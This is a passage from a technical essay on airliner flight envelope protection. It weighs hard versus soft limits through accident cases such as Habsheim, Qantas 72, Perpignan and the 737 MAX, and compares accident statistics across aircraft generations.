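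The captain regained control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Popular accounts say that the crew recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, which a hard limit would have prevented. The flight recorder's highest readings were 4.8 g at 30,552 feet and 5.1 g at 19,083 feet, though it lost data during parts of the dive and may have missed a brief higher peak. Neither recorded peak marks the recovery, because after the second the speed fell to 110 knots or less, well below the stall speed of about 155 knots.

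The second hard pull did slow the descent, and a gentler one would have given the aircraft more time to gain speed. But the aircraft had plenty of height. By the formula above, levelling out from a 68° dive at a true airspeed of 450 knots takes about 6,200 feet at 2.5 g and 2,600 feet at 5 g. The accident shows that a 747 can survive 5 g, but it is poor evidence that this aircraft needed 5 g to recover.

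Airbus replied that its protections would have prevented the upset, and it gave two versions of how. In the version Waldrop reported, an A320 would have stayed in level flight. The 747 could not have stayed level for long, since the NTSB puts its cruising altitude on three engines at 37,000 feet. RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University, likewise comments that only lowering the nose at once could have saved the situation.

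Lauber gave Evans a more plausible version, in which the low-speed protection disconnects the altitude hold and the aircraft descends to gain speed. That protection might still have acted late, because the 747 was already rolling over at 221 knots, well above its stall speed. The bank-angle protection would probably have helped more, if the control surfaces could overcome the uneven thrust.

### American 587 and Habsheim

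In November 2001 an American Airlines A300 flew into the wake of another airliner shortly after leaving New York. The pilot flying pushed the rudder hard from side to side, and the loads broke off the vertical stabiliser. Everyone aboard died. The A300 is not fly-by-wire and had none of the A320's protections, but limits on angle of attack and load factor would not have helped, because the damaging load was sideways. A rudder limit might have helped if it also restricted repeated reversals, which can build up larger loads than a single push.

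Rogers had named severe wake turbulence as a case in which a pilot might need to exceed the limits. Flight 587 could have survived the wake it encountered, but the pilot's response to it destroyed the aircraft.

The dispute over the crash at Habsheim, in eastern France, was about what the protections had stopped the crew from doing. On 26 June 1988, an Air France A320 with 136 people aboard made a low pass at an air show and flew into the trees beyond the runway. Three people died. The captain, Michel Asseline, had planned to fly level at 100 feet near the maximum angle of attack, with alpha floor, which automatically increases thrust, disabled.

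According to the recorder data, the aircraft was at 46 feet and 141 knots, with its engines at idle, sixteen seconds before it hit the first trees. It levelled off at about 30 feet. Four seconds before impact, the crew applied full thrust, with the aircraft at 122 knots and its nose 15° up. The engines reached about 83% of their rated fan speed five seconds after the command, which matched their certification data.

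Asseline said that he had commanded thrust earlier but the engines had not responded, and that the computers had kept him from pulling up. Critics of the investigation claimed that four seconds were missing from the recording, or that someone had swapped the recorders. Airbus replied in 1991 that an investigator working for a film team had synchronised the recordings wrongly. The French investigators found no fault in the aircraft and blamed the low height, low speed, idling engines and late thrust. In 1997 a court convicted Asseline and four others of involuntary manslaughter.

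The angle-of-attack protection did restrict the final pull, but the aircraft needed thrust several seconds earlier. If the recorded data are right, overriding the protection would have gained very little, because the wing was already close to its maximum lift. If the margin below the stall were worth 5% more lift, using it would have raised the aircraft by about 13 feet in four seconds, and a small mistake would probably have stalled it into the trees.

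Habsheim better supports a different objection to hard limits, which is that pilots who trust a limit may fly closer to it. An angle-of-attack limit does not keep the aircraft from hitting trees. Asseline had great confidence in the computers, and the low pass was meant to show that they would keep the aircraft flying however the pilots handled it.

### Force feedback and other compromises

One compromise is to let the pilot feel the limit through the stick. Current Airbus sidesticks give no such cue. In 2015 Schmidt-Skipiol and Hecker tested force feedback on a sidestick that commanded roll rate and load factor, as in an Airbus. They reported that pilots stayed within the safe envelope better and were more aware of the aircraft's situation, while still having the final say.

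Lombaerts and colleagues combined force feedback with limits that adapt to damage or ice. Airline crews flew difficult approaches and landings in a research simulator at Delft, using a model that closely resembled an A320. The team reports that the algorithms supported the crews significantly and helped prevent loss of control. This design can combine stick forces with limits in the control laws, so force feedback does not necessarily let the pilot override the limits.

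Rogers doubted that forces alone would work on a small stick. He cites unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan, which suggested that a rising force makes a poor soft limit on a control that moves only a short distance. He adds that Airbus may have had no choice but to use hard limits once it chose a sidestick. The later simulator studies are more encouraging, but a trial in which pilots know they are being tested cannot reproduce the shock of a real emergency, when a frightened pilot may push straight through the force.

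Rogers preferred a combination in which full back stick gives the best performance inside the limits, as on an Airbus, and a separate action allows more. He suggested a sidestick button that raises the load-factor limit to 3 g on the first press and 3.5 g on the second. Lauber objected that another half g could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one. This need not happen if the angle-of-attack limit stays on. An aircraft whose minimum speed in level flight is 120 knots cannot reach 3 g below 208 knots, so the button would do nothing at 150 knots.

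Lauber's other objection was that pilots would need training in when to press the button, and that there were no data on which to base that training. This is harder to answer, because pilots can rehearse using the F-16's switch for its single purpose, recovery from a deep stall, but a button for unforeseen emergencies has no set procedure to rehearse.

A better limiter could make the button less necessary. Rogers also recommended research on a load-factor limit that varies with weight, speed, Mach number and centre of gravity. A lightly loaded aircraft could then use more than 2.5 g where its structure allowed, without the pilot having to judge the margin.

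### How often would an override save the aircraft?

Suppose that in some large number of flights there are S emergencies in which going past a limit would save the aircraft, and that pilots would use an override correctly in a fraction p of them. Suppose there are also M occasions on which a pilot might go past the limit by mistake, and that a fraction q of these would destroy the aircraft. The override saves more aircraft than it loses if

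p × S > q × M

Nobody has good figures for these quantities. S is especially hard to estimate, because a crew that pulls 3 g and misses a mountain cannot show that 2.5 g would not have been enough. China Airlines 006 and Habsheim are doubtful examples. A real example may be the FedEx DC-10 whose crew used violent manoeuvres in 1994 to keep an armed attacker off balance, although it is unclear which of the A320's limits would have prevented those manoeuvres.

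There is more evidence that M is large. Lombaerts and colleagues cite international safety bodies that found that loss of control in flight was the most frequent primary cause of accidents. Not all of these accidents involve a pilot exceeding a limit, and a soft limit would prevent some of those that do. But the known cases still support hard limits on angle of attack, where exceeding the limit gains almost nothing, and only weakly support an override on load factor.

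The case for letting pilots override a limit is stronger when the limit itself is wrong. Rogers reports a case in which lightning welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors in place, causing false stall warnings. A pilot facing a false limit needs to switch the protection off rather than gain an extra half g, as the 737 MAX accidents later showed.

The 777 has a guarded switch on the overhead panel that turns off the primary flight computers and connects the pilot's controls more directly to the surfaces. Airbus aircraft have no single switch for this, and in 1999 Rogers knew of no approved way for a pilot to override their protections. But crews can remove some hard limits by switching off computers or air data units until the aircraft reverts to a degraded control law, as the crew of a Lufthansa A321 did in 2014.

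Switching off equipment to force the aircraft into alternate law is a poor substitute for an override in a terrain emergency. A warning may come only five seconds before impact, and in alternate law the pilot still could not exceed 2.5 g but could now stall the aircraft. A crew with a faulty sensor and enough height has more time, but must work out which unit to switch off while the aircraft is pitching down.

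## What happens when a protection misreads the aircraft's state?

An angle-of-attack protection acts on a value that the computers calculate from sensors, and that value can be wrong. The protection may push the nose down when no stall is near if the value is too high, or do nothing while the wing stalls if it is too low. A reference governor has the same weakness when a sensor's error exceeds the bound that the governor's designers assumed. Airliner manufacturers try to keep false readings out of the calculation by fitting several sensors and comparing their readings.

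### How the computers compare sensors

An Airbus measures angle of attack with three vanes, small fins on the fuselage that turn to line up with the airflow. Each vane feeds an air data reference (ADR), a unit that corrects the reading for the way the fuselage disturbs the air and sends the result to the flight control computers.

The usual way to combine three readings is to take the median. If the readings are 2°, 2.3° and 50°, the median is 2.3°, while the mean is 18.1°. As long as two of the readings are right, the median is one of them or lies between them. The computers can also reject a sensor that stays too far from the median for too long. Both methods depend on the majority being right.

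The assumption that two sensors won't be wrong in the same way at once was doubtful on the A330 and A340, which have one angle-of-attack vane on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways through the air, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left one. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the computers rejected a correct left-hand reading during an A340 test flight in December 1991 because both right-hand readings were temporarily wrong.

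Airbus then redesigned the procedure. The computers used the average of the left-hand reading and one right-hand reading. If either strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Airbus considered this the longest time the aircraft could safely rely on an old value in a fast manoeuvre. The computers then had to take a fresh average, without comparing it with the median or applying their usual limit on how fast the value could change. A separate check rejected any sensor that disagreed for more than one second, so a sensor with a lasting fault would already have been excluded.

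### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three data units began to send false values. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit's processor was probably attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another. The angle-of-attack vanes and the other two units were working. The flight recorder captured dozens of spikes in the left-hand angle-of-attack values, most at 50.6°.

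For almost two minutes the spikes did not move the controls, because the computers bridged them with the stored value. Then one spike was present at exactly the wrong time. Airbus reconstructed the sequence in a simulator:

| Time since the earlier spike began | Left-hand reading | Right-hand reading | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
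| Spike over, before 1.2 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The median would have stayed near 2.3°. Airbus had stopped using it as the input so that two wrong sensors could not override a correct one, but the replacement allowed a single faulty unit to corrupt the input. The limit on the rate of change prolonged the error by slowing the return to the true value after the spike ended.

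The computers added together nose-down elevator commands from two functions. The angle-of-attack protection contributed 4°. Anti pitch-up compensation, which acts above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear retracted, contributed the other 6°. At high Mach numbers and angles of attack, the tips of a swept wing can stall first, which moves the centre of lift forward and tends to raise the nose. The compensation counters this by pushing the nose down.

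The false value was also low enough to seem plausible. The computers switch to alternate law if the angle of attack they are using exceeds 30°, but they were using the average of a 50.6° reading and a 2.3° reading, which is about 26°. A spike would have had to exceed about 58° to trigger the switch. Even then, the switch would have removed only the protection's 4°, because the anti pitch-up compensation also works in alternate law.

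The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The recorder, near the aircraft's centre of gravity, measured −0.8 g, and the load at the back of the cabin probably went beyond −1.2 g. The captain pulled back on the stick almost at once, but the stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb back. The pitch-down injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 seated passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and people without belts suffered more and worse injuries. The loads stayed within the aircraft's normal operating limits, so a protection can injure people badly without taking the aircraft outside its envelope.

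A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. Airbus could reproduce the second pitch-down only with at least four spikes in succession.

Each flight control computer has two channels that make the same calculation and compare results. Both channels were using the false angle of attack, and the comparisons detected a problem only because the channels sampled the data at slightly different times. The resulting faults took the computers out of their normal roles one after another, and during the second pitch-down the aircraft dropped into alternate law, which removed the angle-of-attack protection. None of the comparisons had identified the faulty data unit.

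The crew could not easily identify it either. The unit marked its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid, but most of its air data as valid. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. The message to switch off the faulty ADR did not appear until more than half an hour after the trouble began. Airbus later issued a new procedure. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault in December 2008, its crew switched off the ADR within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

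### Why the safety analysis missed the fault

Airbus's safety assessment from the early 1990s listed a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". The only cause Airbus identified was two data units giving wrong angles of attack at the same time. Airbus calculated from the suppliers' failure rates that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

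Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the computers could handle them. In its experience, a flight had few or no spikes. The supplier's analysis of how the data unit could fail did not include a stream of false values marked as valid. Simulations and flight tests did not reveal the weakness, and Airbus said it could not test every combination of inputs to such a complex system.

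The ATSB found the accident rate acceptable under the certification rules. One case in 28 million flight hours is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the rules allowed up to 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure. Airbus had set a stricter target of 10⁻⁹. If the true rate had met that target, the chance of at least one such event in those hours would have been about 3%. A single event cannot establish a rate, but this one suggests that the calculation was too optimistic.

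Nobody had predicted this fault, and it would probably have done more harm if the protection had worked the same way near the ground. Below 500 feet, the protection acts only after the angle of attack has been too high for two seconds, and the computers would already have rejected a sensor that spiked for that long. Anti pitch-up compensation does not act at approach speeds. Airbus simulated a false command just above 500 feet, and the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

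Airbus has since redesigned the A330 and A340 procedure. The A320 and A380 never had the 1.2-second memory, so this pattern of spikes would not have significantly affected them, although the A320 family was vulnerable to another kind of error.

### Two frozen vanes near Pamplona

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people aboard. About eight minutes later, as the aircraft climbed through 19,500 feet, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigators. The corrected angle of attack from those two vanes stayed at about 4.5° for the next hour and a half.

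The frozen reading was a normal angle and at first caused no trouble. But alpha prot, the angle at which the protection engages, falls as Mach number rises. As the aircraft climbed, its Mach number increased and alpha prot fell to the frozen reading. At Mach 0.675, alpha prot was 4.2° and alpha max, the highest angle the pilot can command, was 5.8°.

The autopilot was still flying the aircraft, because it disconnects itself only when the angle of attack reaches 1° above alpha prot, which was 5.2° at that moment. The captain and co-pilot saw the band marking the protection rising unusually fast on the speed scale. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to gain speed, then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose. This was a reasonable response to an apparently low speed, but it activated the protection immediately.

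Normally the measured angle falls to alpha prot as the nose drops, and the correction ends. Here the measured angle could not fall, so the computers kept pushing the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick back by up to three quarters of its travel, but the aircraft still pitched from 4.5° nose-up to 3.5° nose-down and was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet.

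Diving made the error more dangerous because a higher Mach number further lowers both alpha prot and alpha max. To hold level flight at Mach 0.79, the captain had to keep the stick about two thirds of the way back. If the commanded angle of attack rises linearly with stick position from alpha prot to alpha max, and the gap between them was still 1.6°, alpha max was then about 5°. If alpha max had fallen below the frozen reading of 4.5°, even full back stick would have commanded an angle lower than the measured one, and the computers would have kept lowering the nose. Airbus later warned airlines that this could happen.

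About a minute after the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one working, because it disagreed with the two frozen ones. This did not cause the dive, since these computers use only sensors 1 and 2 while both are available. But it led to a maintenance message naming sensor 3, which misled technicians on the ground into suggesting that the crew switch off ADR 3 if necessary. The crew did so, and it made no difference.

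After looking at the readings again, the technicians realised that the other two vanes might be frozen. At 8:59, almost an hour after the dive began, the crew switched off ADR 2. The computers had already rejected ADR 3, so only one ADR remained and the aircraft switched to alternate law. This disabled the protection, so the crew no longer had to hold the stick back. The automatic trim and the autopilot worked again, and the crew flew on to their destination.

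Airbus made a similar action the official emergency procedure in December 2014, when it told A320-family crews in a bulletin to switch off two of the three ADRs if the protection engaged wrongly. The European regulator made this mandatory the next day. Airbus issued a similar bulletin for the A330 and A340. A later US rule requires airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 family and test the heating of others. The BFU examined the three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain why two had stuck.

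### The protection that never came at Perpignan

Frozen vanes had already caused a fatal A320 accident by making the angle of attack appear too low. BEA's *Information Sheet I* describes the accident, which happened on 27 November 2008 during a flight to check the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Two XL Airways pilots were at the controls, an Air New Zealand pilot sat behind them, and four other people were aboard.

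Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the vanes. Water entered two of the sensors and froze in cruise. Albright (2016), who reproduces the French investigators' findings, gives the stuck angles as 4.2° and 3.8°. These are local angles at the vanes, before correction for the effect of the fuselage, so they cannot be compared directly with the Pamplona figures. The sensor monitoring system gave no warning because both vanes had stopped at nearly the same time and angle.

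One item on the list was to slow the aircraft until its angle-of-attack protections engaged. Flight Safety Foundation notes that Airbus' manual calls for at least one qualified test pilot, an altitude of 10,000 feet or more, and a briefing on the minimum speeds. The crew met none of these conditions. After air traffic control refused some of their manoeuvres, they did the check during the approach to Perpignan, at about 3,000 feet.

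The aircraft slowed to 107 knots, its minimum speed under the protection, but the protection didn't activate because the computers were still using a cruising angle of attack. The captain kept slowing down and waited for it to intervene. At 99 knots, with the nose 18.6° up, the stall warning sounded, triggered by the third vane, which was still working.

The frozen readings had also disabled two other defences. The speed scale marks the speeds at which the protections should engage, which the computers calculate from the angle of attack. With the angle frozen, these marks moved down the scale as the aircraft slowed, so the crew never saw the speed reach them. Automatic trim should stop at alpha prot, but the measured angle never reached that value, so the computers kept moving the stabiliser to its nose-up limit.

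The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward. Thrust from the engines, mounted under the wing, also pitched the nose up, and with the stabiliser at its limit the elevator was not powerful enough to hold it down. The computers switched to direct law and displayed a message to trim by hand, but nobody did. The nose rose to 57°, the speed fell below 40 knots, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first stall warning, killing all seven people on board.

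In both accidents, the vanes froze at an angle that was correct at the time but became wrong when the aircraft's state changed. At Pamplona, the threshold fell below the frozen reading while the wing was nowhere near a stall. At Perpignan, the true angle rose past the threshold while the reading stayed the same. A crew who know that two vanes are stuck cannot tell whether the protection will act too soon or fail to act unless they also know how the flight has changed since the vanes froze.

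The Perpignan crew also made serious mistakes, and BEA's findings list the improvised check and its low altitude alongside the frozen sensors. An ordinary flight with the same fault might have landed without incident. But this crew were testing the protection and relying on it to work, so they had deliberately removed the speed margin that would otherwise have kept them safe.

### Why voting fails when errors are correlated

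Voting works well when sensors fail independently. Suppose each vane sticks once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, two particular vanes will stick in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both vanes, such as water or extreme cold. The probability of a double failure rises to

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

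which is a thousand times higher. The result depends almost entirely on how often the vanes share a cause, and manufacturers have little data on this until accidents happen.

A shared cause also makes the wrong readings agree. Vanes that break independently will probably show different angles, but two that freeze together in steady flight will show almost the same angle because they were measuring the same airflow when they stopped. A check that compares the vanes counts this agreement as evidence that both are right, and may then reject the vane that is still moving.

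A fourth identical vane would help only if the shared cause left enough vanes working. Different kinds of measurement are more useful because the same cold or water is less likely to affect them. Inertial sensors measure pitch attitude and vertical speed without touching the airflow. With the wings level and no rising or sinking air, the angle of attack is roughly

α ≈ θ − γ

where θ is the pitch attitude and γ is the angle of the flight path above the horizon. When the captain took over near Pamplona, the pitch was −3.5° and the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute. At a true airspeed of about 430 knots, its path sloped down at 5.3°, so its angle of attack was only about 2°. The protection was using 4.5°. The same calculation for Perpignan gives a true angle close to 20° when the stall warning sounded.

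This estimate can also be wrong. At 430 knots, air rising at 10 knots increases the true angle of attack by 1.3°, and the formula does not account for the change. The estimate could reveal that a vane has been stuck for several minutes, but it could not replace the vane in a gust, when the protection may be needed immediately.

The aircraft at Perpignan already compared two estimates of its weight. One set of computers calculated it from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. Lift at a fixed angle is proportional to the square of the speed, so the estimate based on the frozen vanes would fall as the aircraft slowed. A message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it. The protection did not use this comparison, which could have exposed the false angle.

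### MCAS and the 737 MAX

On Boeing's 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) originally took angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two vanes on each flight and did not compare it with the other. False readings contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

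The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine casings produce extra lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which helps raise the nose. The pilot needs less additional pull on the column as the aircraft approaches a stall, but certification rules require the pull to keep increasing. MCAS offset this effect by moving the whole horizontal stabiliser to push the aircraft's nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted.

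Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, and it acted only if the angle of attack and the load factor were both high. Flight tests later showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, where a stall can begin at about 1 g, so Boeing removed the load-factor condition and raised the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6° to 2.5°. Removing the condition also removed the independent measurement that might have contradicted a faulty angle-of-attack vane.

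On the Lion Air flight, the left vane read about 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about nine seconds at a time. It stopped when the captain used the trim switches to raise the nose, but started again five seconds later if the measured angle was still high. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. On the Ethiopian flight, the left reading jumped to about 75° shortly after take-off. The crew used the cutout switches to stop the stabiliser's electric motor, but could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the air loads at high speed. They restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

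The A330's false command stopped when the computed angle of attack fell, and the pilot regained control of the elevator. On the 737, the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it, so each new command could add to the last. A system that repeats a limited action whenever its sensor reads high has much more authority than a single action suggests.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond quickly. The NTSB criticised this assumption in 2019 because Boeing's tests had not reproduced the stall warning and other alerts that a false angle-of-attack reading would also cause. The Qantas crew similarly faced many alerts at once.

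Boeing's redesign compares both vanes and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. Comparing two vanes can reveal a disagreement but not which vane is faulty, so the safe response is to switch MCAS off, which is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it. MCAS also now acts only once for each rise in angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilot is unable to counter it with the column. These two changes are arguably more valuable than the comparison, since they limit the harm if both vanes give the same wrong reading.

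People disagree about whether MCAS counts as envelope protection. Boeing says its purpose was to make the column forces feel right, not to prevent stalls, but many press reports called it an anti-stall system. MCAS has no equivalent of alpha max, and a pilot can still pull the aircraft into a stall. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, said that MCAS and a related function might count as stall protection, depending on how the aircraft stalled without them.

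MCAS makes the pilot pull harder as the angle of attack rises, but it does not enforce a limit. It comes close to being an envelope protection if that term includes anything that resists a command towards the edge of the envelope. For safety analysis, the label matters less than what MCAS could do. It could move a powerful control surface without a pilot's command, based on one measurement, so it needed the same scrutiny as a protection.

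### The 2025 A320 recall

Sensor checks cannot catch an error that arises later, inside the computer. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in cruise with the autopilot engaged. It diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital.

Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. The European regulator's emergency directive named a malfunction in an elevator and aileron computer as a possible contributing factor. It warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the structure. The recall affected about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. For most of them, engineers only had to reinstall an earlier version of the software, and airlines completed almost all the work within days. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

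Neither Airbus nor the regulator attributed the event to a false angle of attack, so it differs from the vane failures. It is more like Qantas 72, because in both cases the suspected fault was in a computer and working vanes could not have prevented it. In the Qantas case, the ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip in the faulty data unit, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

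### When a warning may be true

A crew that suspects bad data still has to decide which warnings to believe. The stall warnings on Qantas 72 were false, whereas the one at Perpignan was correct and came from the only working vane. *AAIB untersucht Mayday-Notfall bei British Airways* (aero.de, 2026) reports that an air data reference failure set off a stall warning in a British Airways A320 approaching Heathrow on 6 July 2026. The crew continued in alternate law and responded to a second warning at 3,000 feet with a recovery manoeuvre that may have been abrupt. The aircraft landed safely, and British investigators opened an inquiry.

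Airbus' instruction to begin a stall recovery at any sign of a stall is sensible because ignoring a real warning is usually worse than obeying a false one. Close to the ground, however, an unnecessary recovery uses up height, and the crew may have only seconds to check the warning against pitch, thrust and airspeed.

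## Have protections made flying safer, and what happens when they drop out?

Airbus credits envelope protection with an 89% reduction in loss-of-control hull losses on the latest generation of airliners, compared with the generation before it. A hull loss is an accident that destroys the aircraft or leaves it not worth repairing. The latest generation has also had 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents. Both figures are per flight and come from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which covers 1958 to 2025.

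The difference is too large to be luck, but the two generations differ in more than their control laws.

### What the rates compare

Airbus groups jets into generations by their technology. The third generation dates from 1980 and has electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, which began with the A320, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and accounted for 59% of that year's 35.2 million flights. The table gives average rates per million flights for the ten years to 2025.

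| Type of accident | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, loss of control | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fatal, flown into the ground under control | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fatal, all causes | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Hull loss, all causes | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Air France 447 crashed in 2009, so it counts towards the 91% but not towards the table. The zero for loss of control is still strong evidence of a real difference. At the third generation's rate, 100 million flights would produce six fatal loss-of-control accidents on average, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 400. The fourth generation almost certainly flew more than that over the decade, since it made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, the airlines' trade body counted no loss-of-control accidents at all that year, but a single good year would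 prove little.

Airbus's definitions make protections look somewhat better than they are. They cover only revenue flights, so the seven deaths on the Perpignan check flight do not count. The loss-of-control category also excludes accidents due mainly to a system failure, so it could leave out a crash that began with a misfiring protection. Airbus defines a fatal accident as one that kills or seriously injures someone, but it listed a 2025 crash landing in Toronto as non-fatal, although Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) records two serious injuries. The figures therefore probably also omit the 12 people seriously hurt on Qantas 72.

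### How much of the difference is due to protection?

Many third-generation jets are old, and some of these now carry cargo. The MD-11 that crashed at Louisville in November 2025 was 34 years old. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture for the long decline in accident rates.

Other kinds of accident give a rough measure of these differences. An angle-of-attack limit cannot keep an aircraft on a runway, yet over the whole period the fourth generation has had 60% fewer fatal runway excursions per flight than the third. Suppose that everything apart from envelope protection also reduced loss-of-control accidents by 60%. The fourth generation would then have 40% of the third's rate, but it actually has 9%. The reduction left for protection to explain is

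1 − 0.09 / 0.40 ≈ 78%

The ten-year figures support the same conclusion. Newer jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights from causes other than loss of control, half the older jets' rate of 0.08, but they had no fatal loss-of-control accidents.

This estimate assumes that the other improvements affect both kinds of accident equally, which is doubtful. Better training in stall recovery, for example, would prevent loss of control but not runway accidents, so the estimate would wrongly count its effect as part of protection's. Airbus also attributes part of the runway improvement to energy management systems that arrived with the fourth generation. If so, the general improvement was smaller than 60%, and protection may have had a larger effect than estimated.

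A fairer comparison would match aircraft of similar size and use. Boeing's figures make this possible for accidents of all causes combined, from each type's introduction to 2025.

| Aircraft | Limits | Fatal hull losses | All hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 family, before the neo | Hard | 14 | 32 |
| 737-600 to -900 | No fly-by-wire protection | 11 | 23 |
| 777 | Soft | 2 | 4 |
| 787 | Soft | 0 | 0 |

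The A320 family has had 0.07 fatal hull losses per million departures, and these 737s, which Airbus places in the third generation, have had 0.08. These rates are much closer than the generation averages, which suggests that much of the gap between the generations comes from types older than these 737s. The small difference does not refute the 91% figure. Loss of control accounts for about 32% of fatal accidents over the last 20 years, so preventing 91% of it would lower the overall rate by only about 29%, from 0.08 to just under 0.06. With 14 accidents in one group and 11 in the other, there are too few to reliably detect a difference of that size.

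Airbus's fourth-generation category also includes Boeing's 777 and 787, so that generation's decade without a fatal loss-of-control accident covers soft limits as well as hard ones. The figures therefore support envelope protection in general but don't show that Airbus's hard limits are safer than Boeing's soft ones. The table's record of soft-limit aircraft is incomplete. Both manufacturers leave out the Air India 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators have not determined its cause.

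### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Accident rates cannot show what would have happened to a particular aircraft without its protection. The US Air Force has better evidence from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to DefenceTalk, the system flies a recovery manoeuvre only when impact is imminent.

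The system's designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system acts late because of this ranking. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and pulling up early would spoil their missions. The recovery starts automatically, but according to Defence Blog, the pilot can override it.

Air Combat Command reports that the development programme recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure, although this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560. By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is the highest official count, though later saves may have raised it. The laboratory also estimates that three quarters of F-16 deaths come from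 flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these.

The fourth confirmed save shows why this evidence is persuasive. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that the pilot was unconscious. According to Fighter Sweep, the system began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. If the dive was at 60° and the recovery pulled 5 g, the aircraft lost about 4,400 feet while levelling out, by the dive formula used earlier. Without the system, the pilot would have had to wake up within seconds to recover.

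An unconscious pilot cannot use the override, but a disoriented pilot could cancel a recovery that was needed. Still, Auto GCAS intervenes so rarely and so late that pilots have few reasons to override it. An airliner's angle-of-attack limit has to work during manoeuvres that the pilot is flying deliberately, so its contribution is harder to determine afterwards.

### The ditching on the Hudson

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways A320 flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and three and a half minutes later the crew ditched in the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived, five of them with serious injuries.

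The aircraft kept its protections because the captain immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity. The NTSB concluded that the aircraft would otherwise have dropped out of normal law. Airbus had written the checklist for a double engine failure with failures above 20,000 feet in mind. Starting the unit came late in that checklist, and the crew ran out of time before they reached it.

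The captain meant to keep a safe margin above the stall, but over the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed the crew could normally select. A spoken low-speed warning should have alerted them, but repeated ground-proximity warnings took priority and suppressed it. The angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. The captain began to pull back at about 100 feet, and for the last two seconds he was able to hold the stick fully back, raising the nose to soften the impact, without any risk of stalling.

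Full back stick normally commands alpha max, which was 17.5° at the crew's flap setting. The aircraft hit the water at 125 knots with an angle of attack of only 13° to 14°. An Airbus simulation showed that the flight control system had weakened the captain's nose-up inputs below 100 feet. The protection includes features that reduce the response to the stick under certain conditions, but Airbus did not cover these features in its pilot training.

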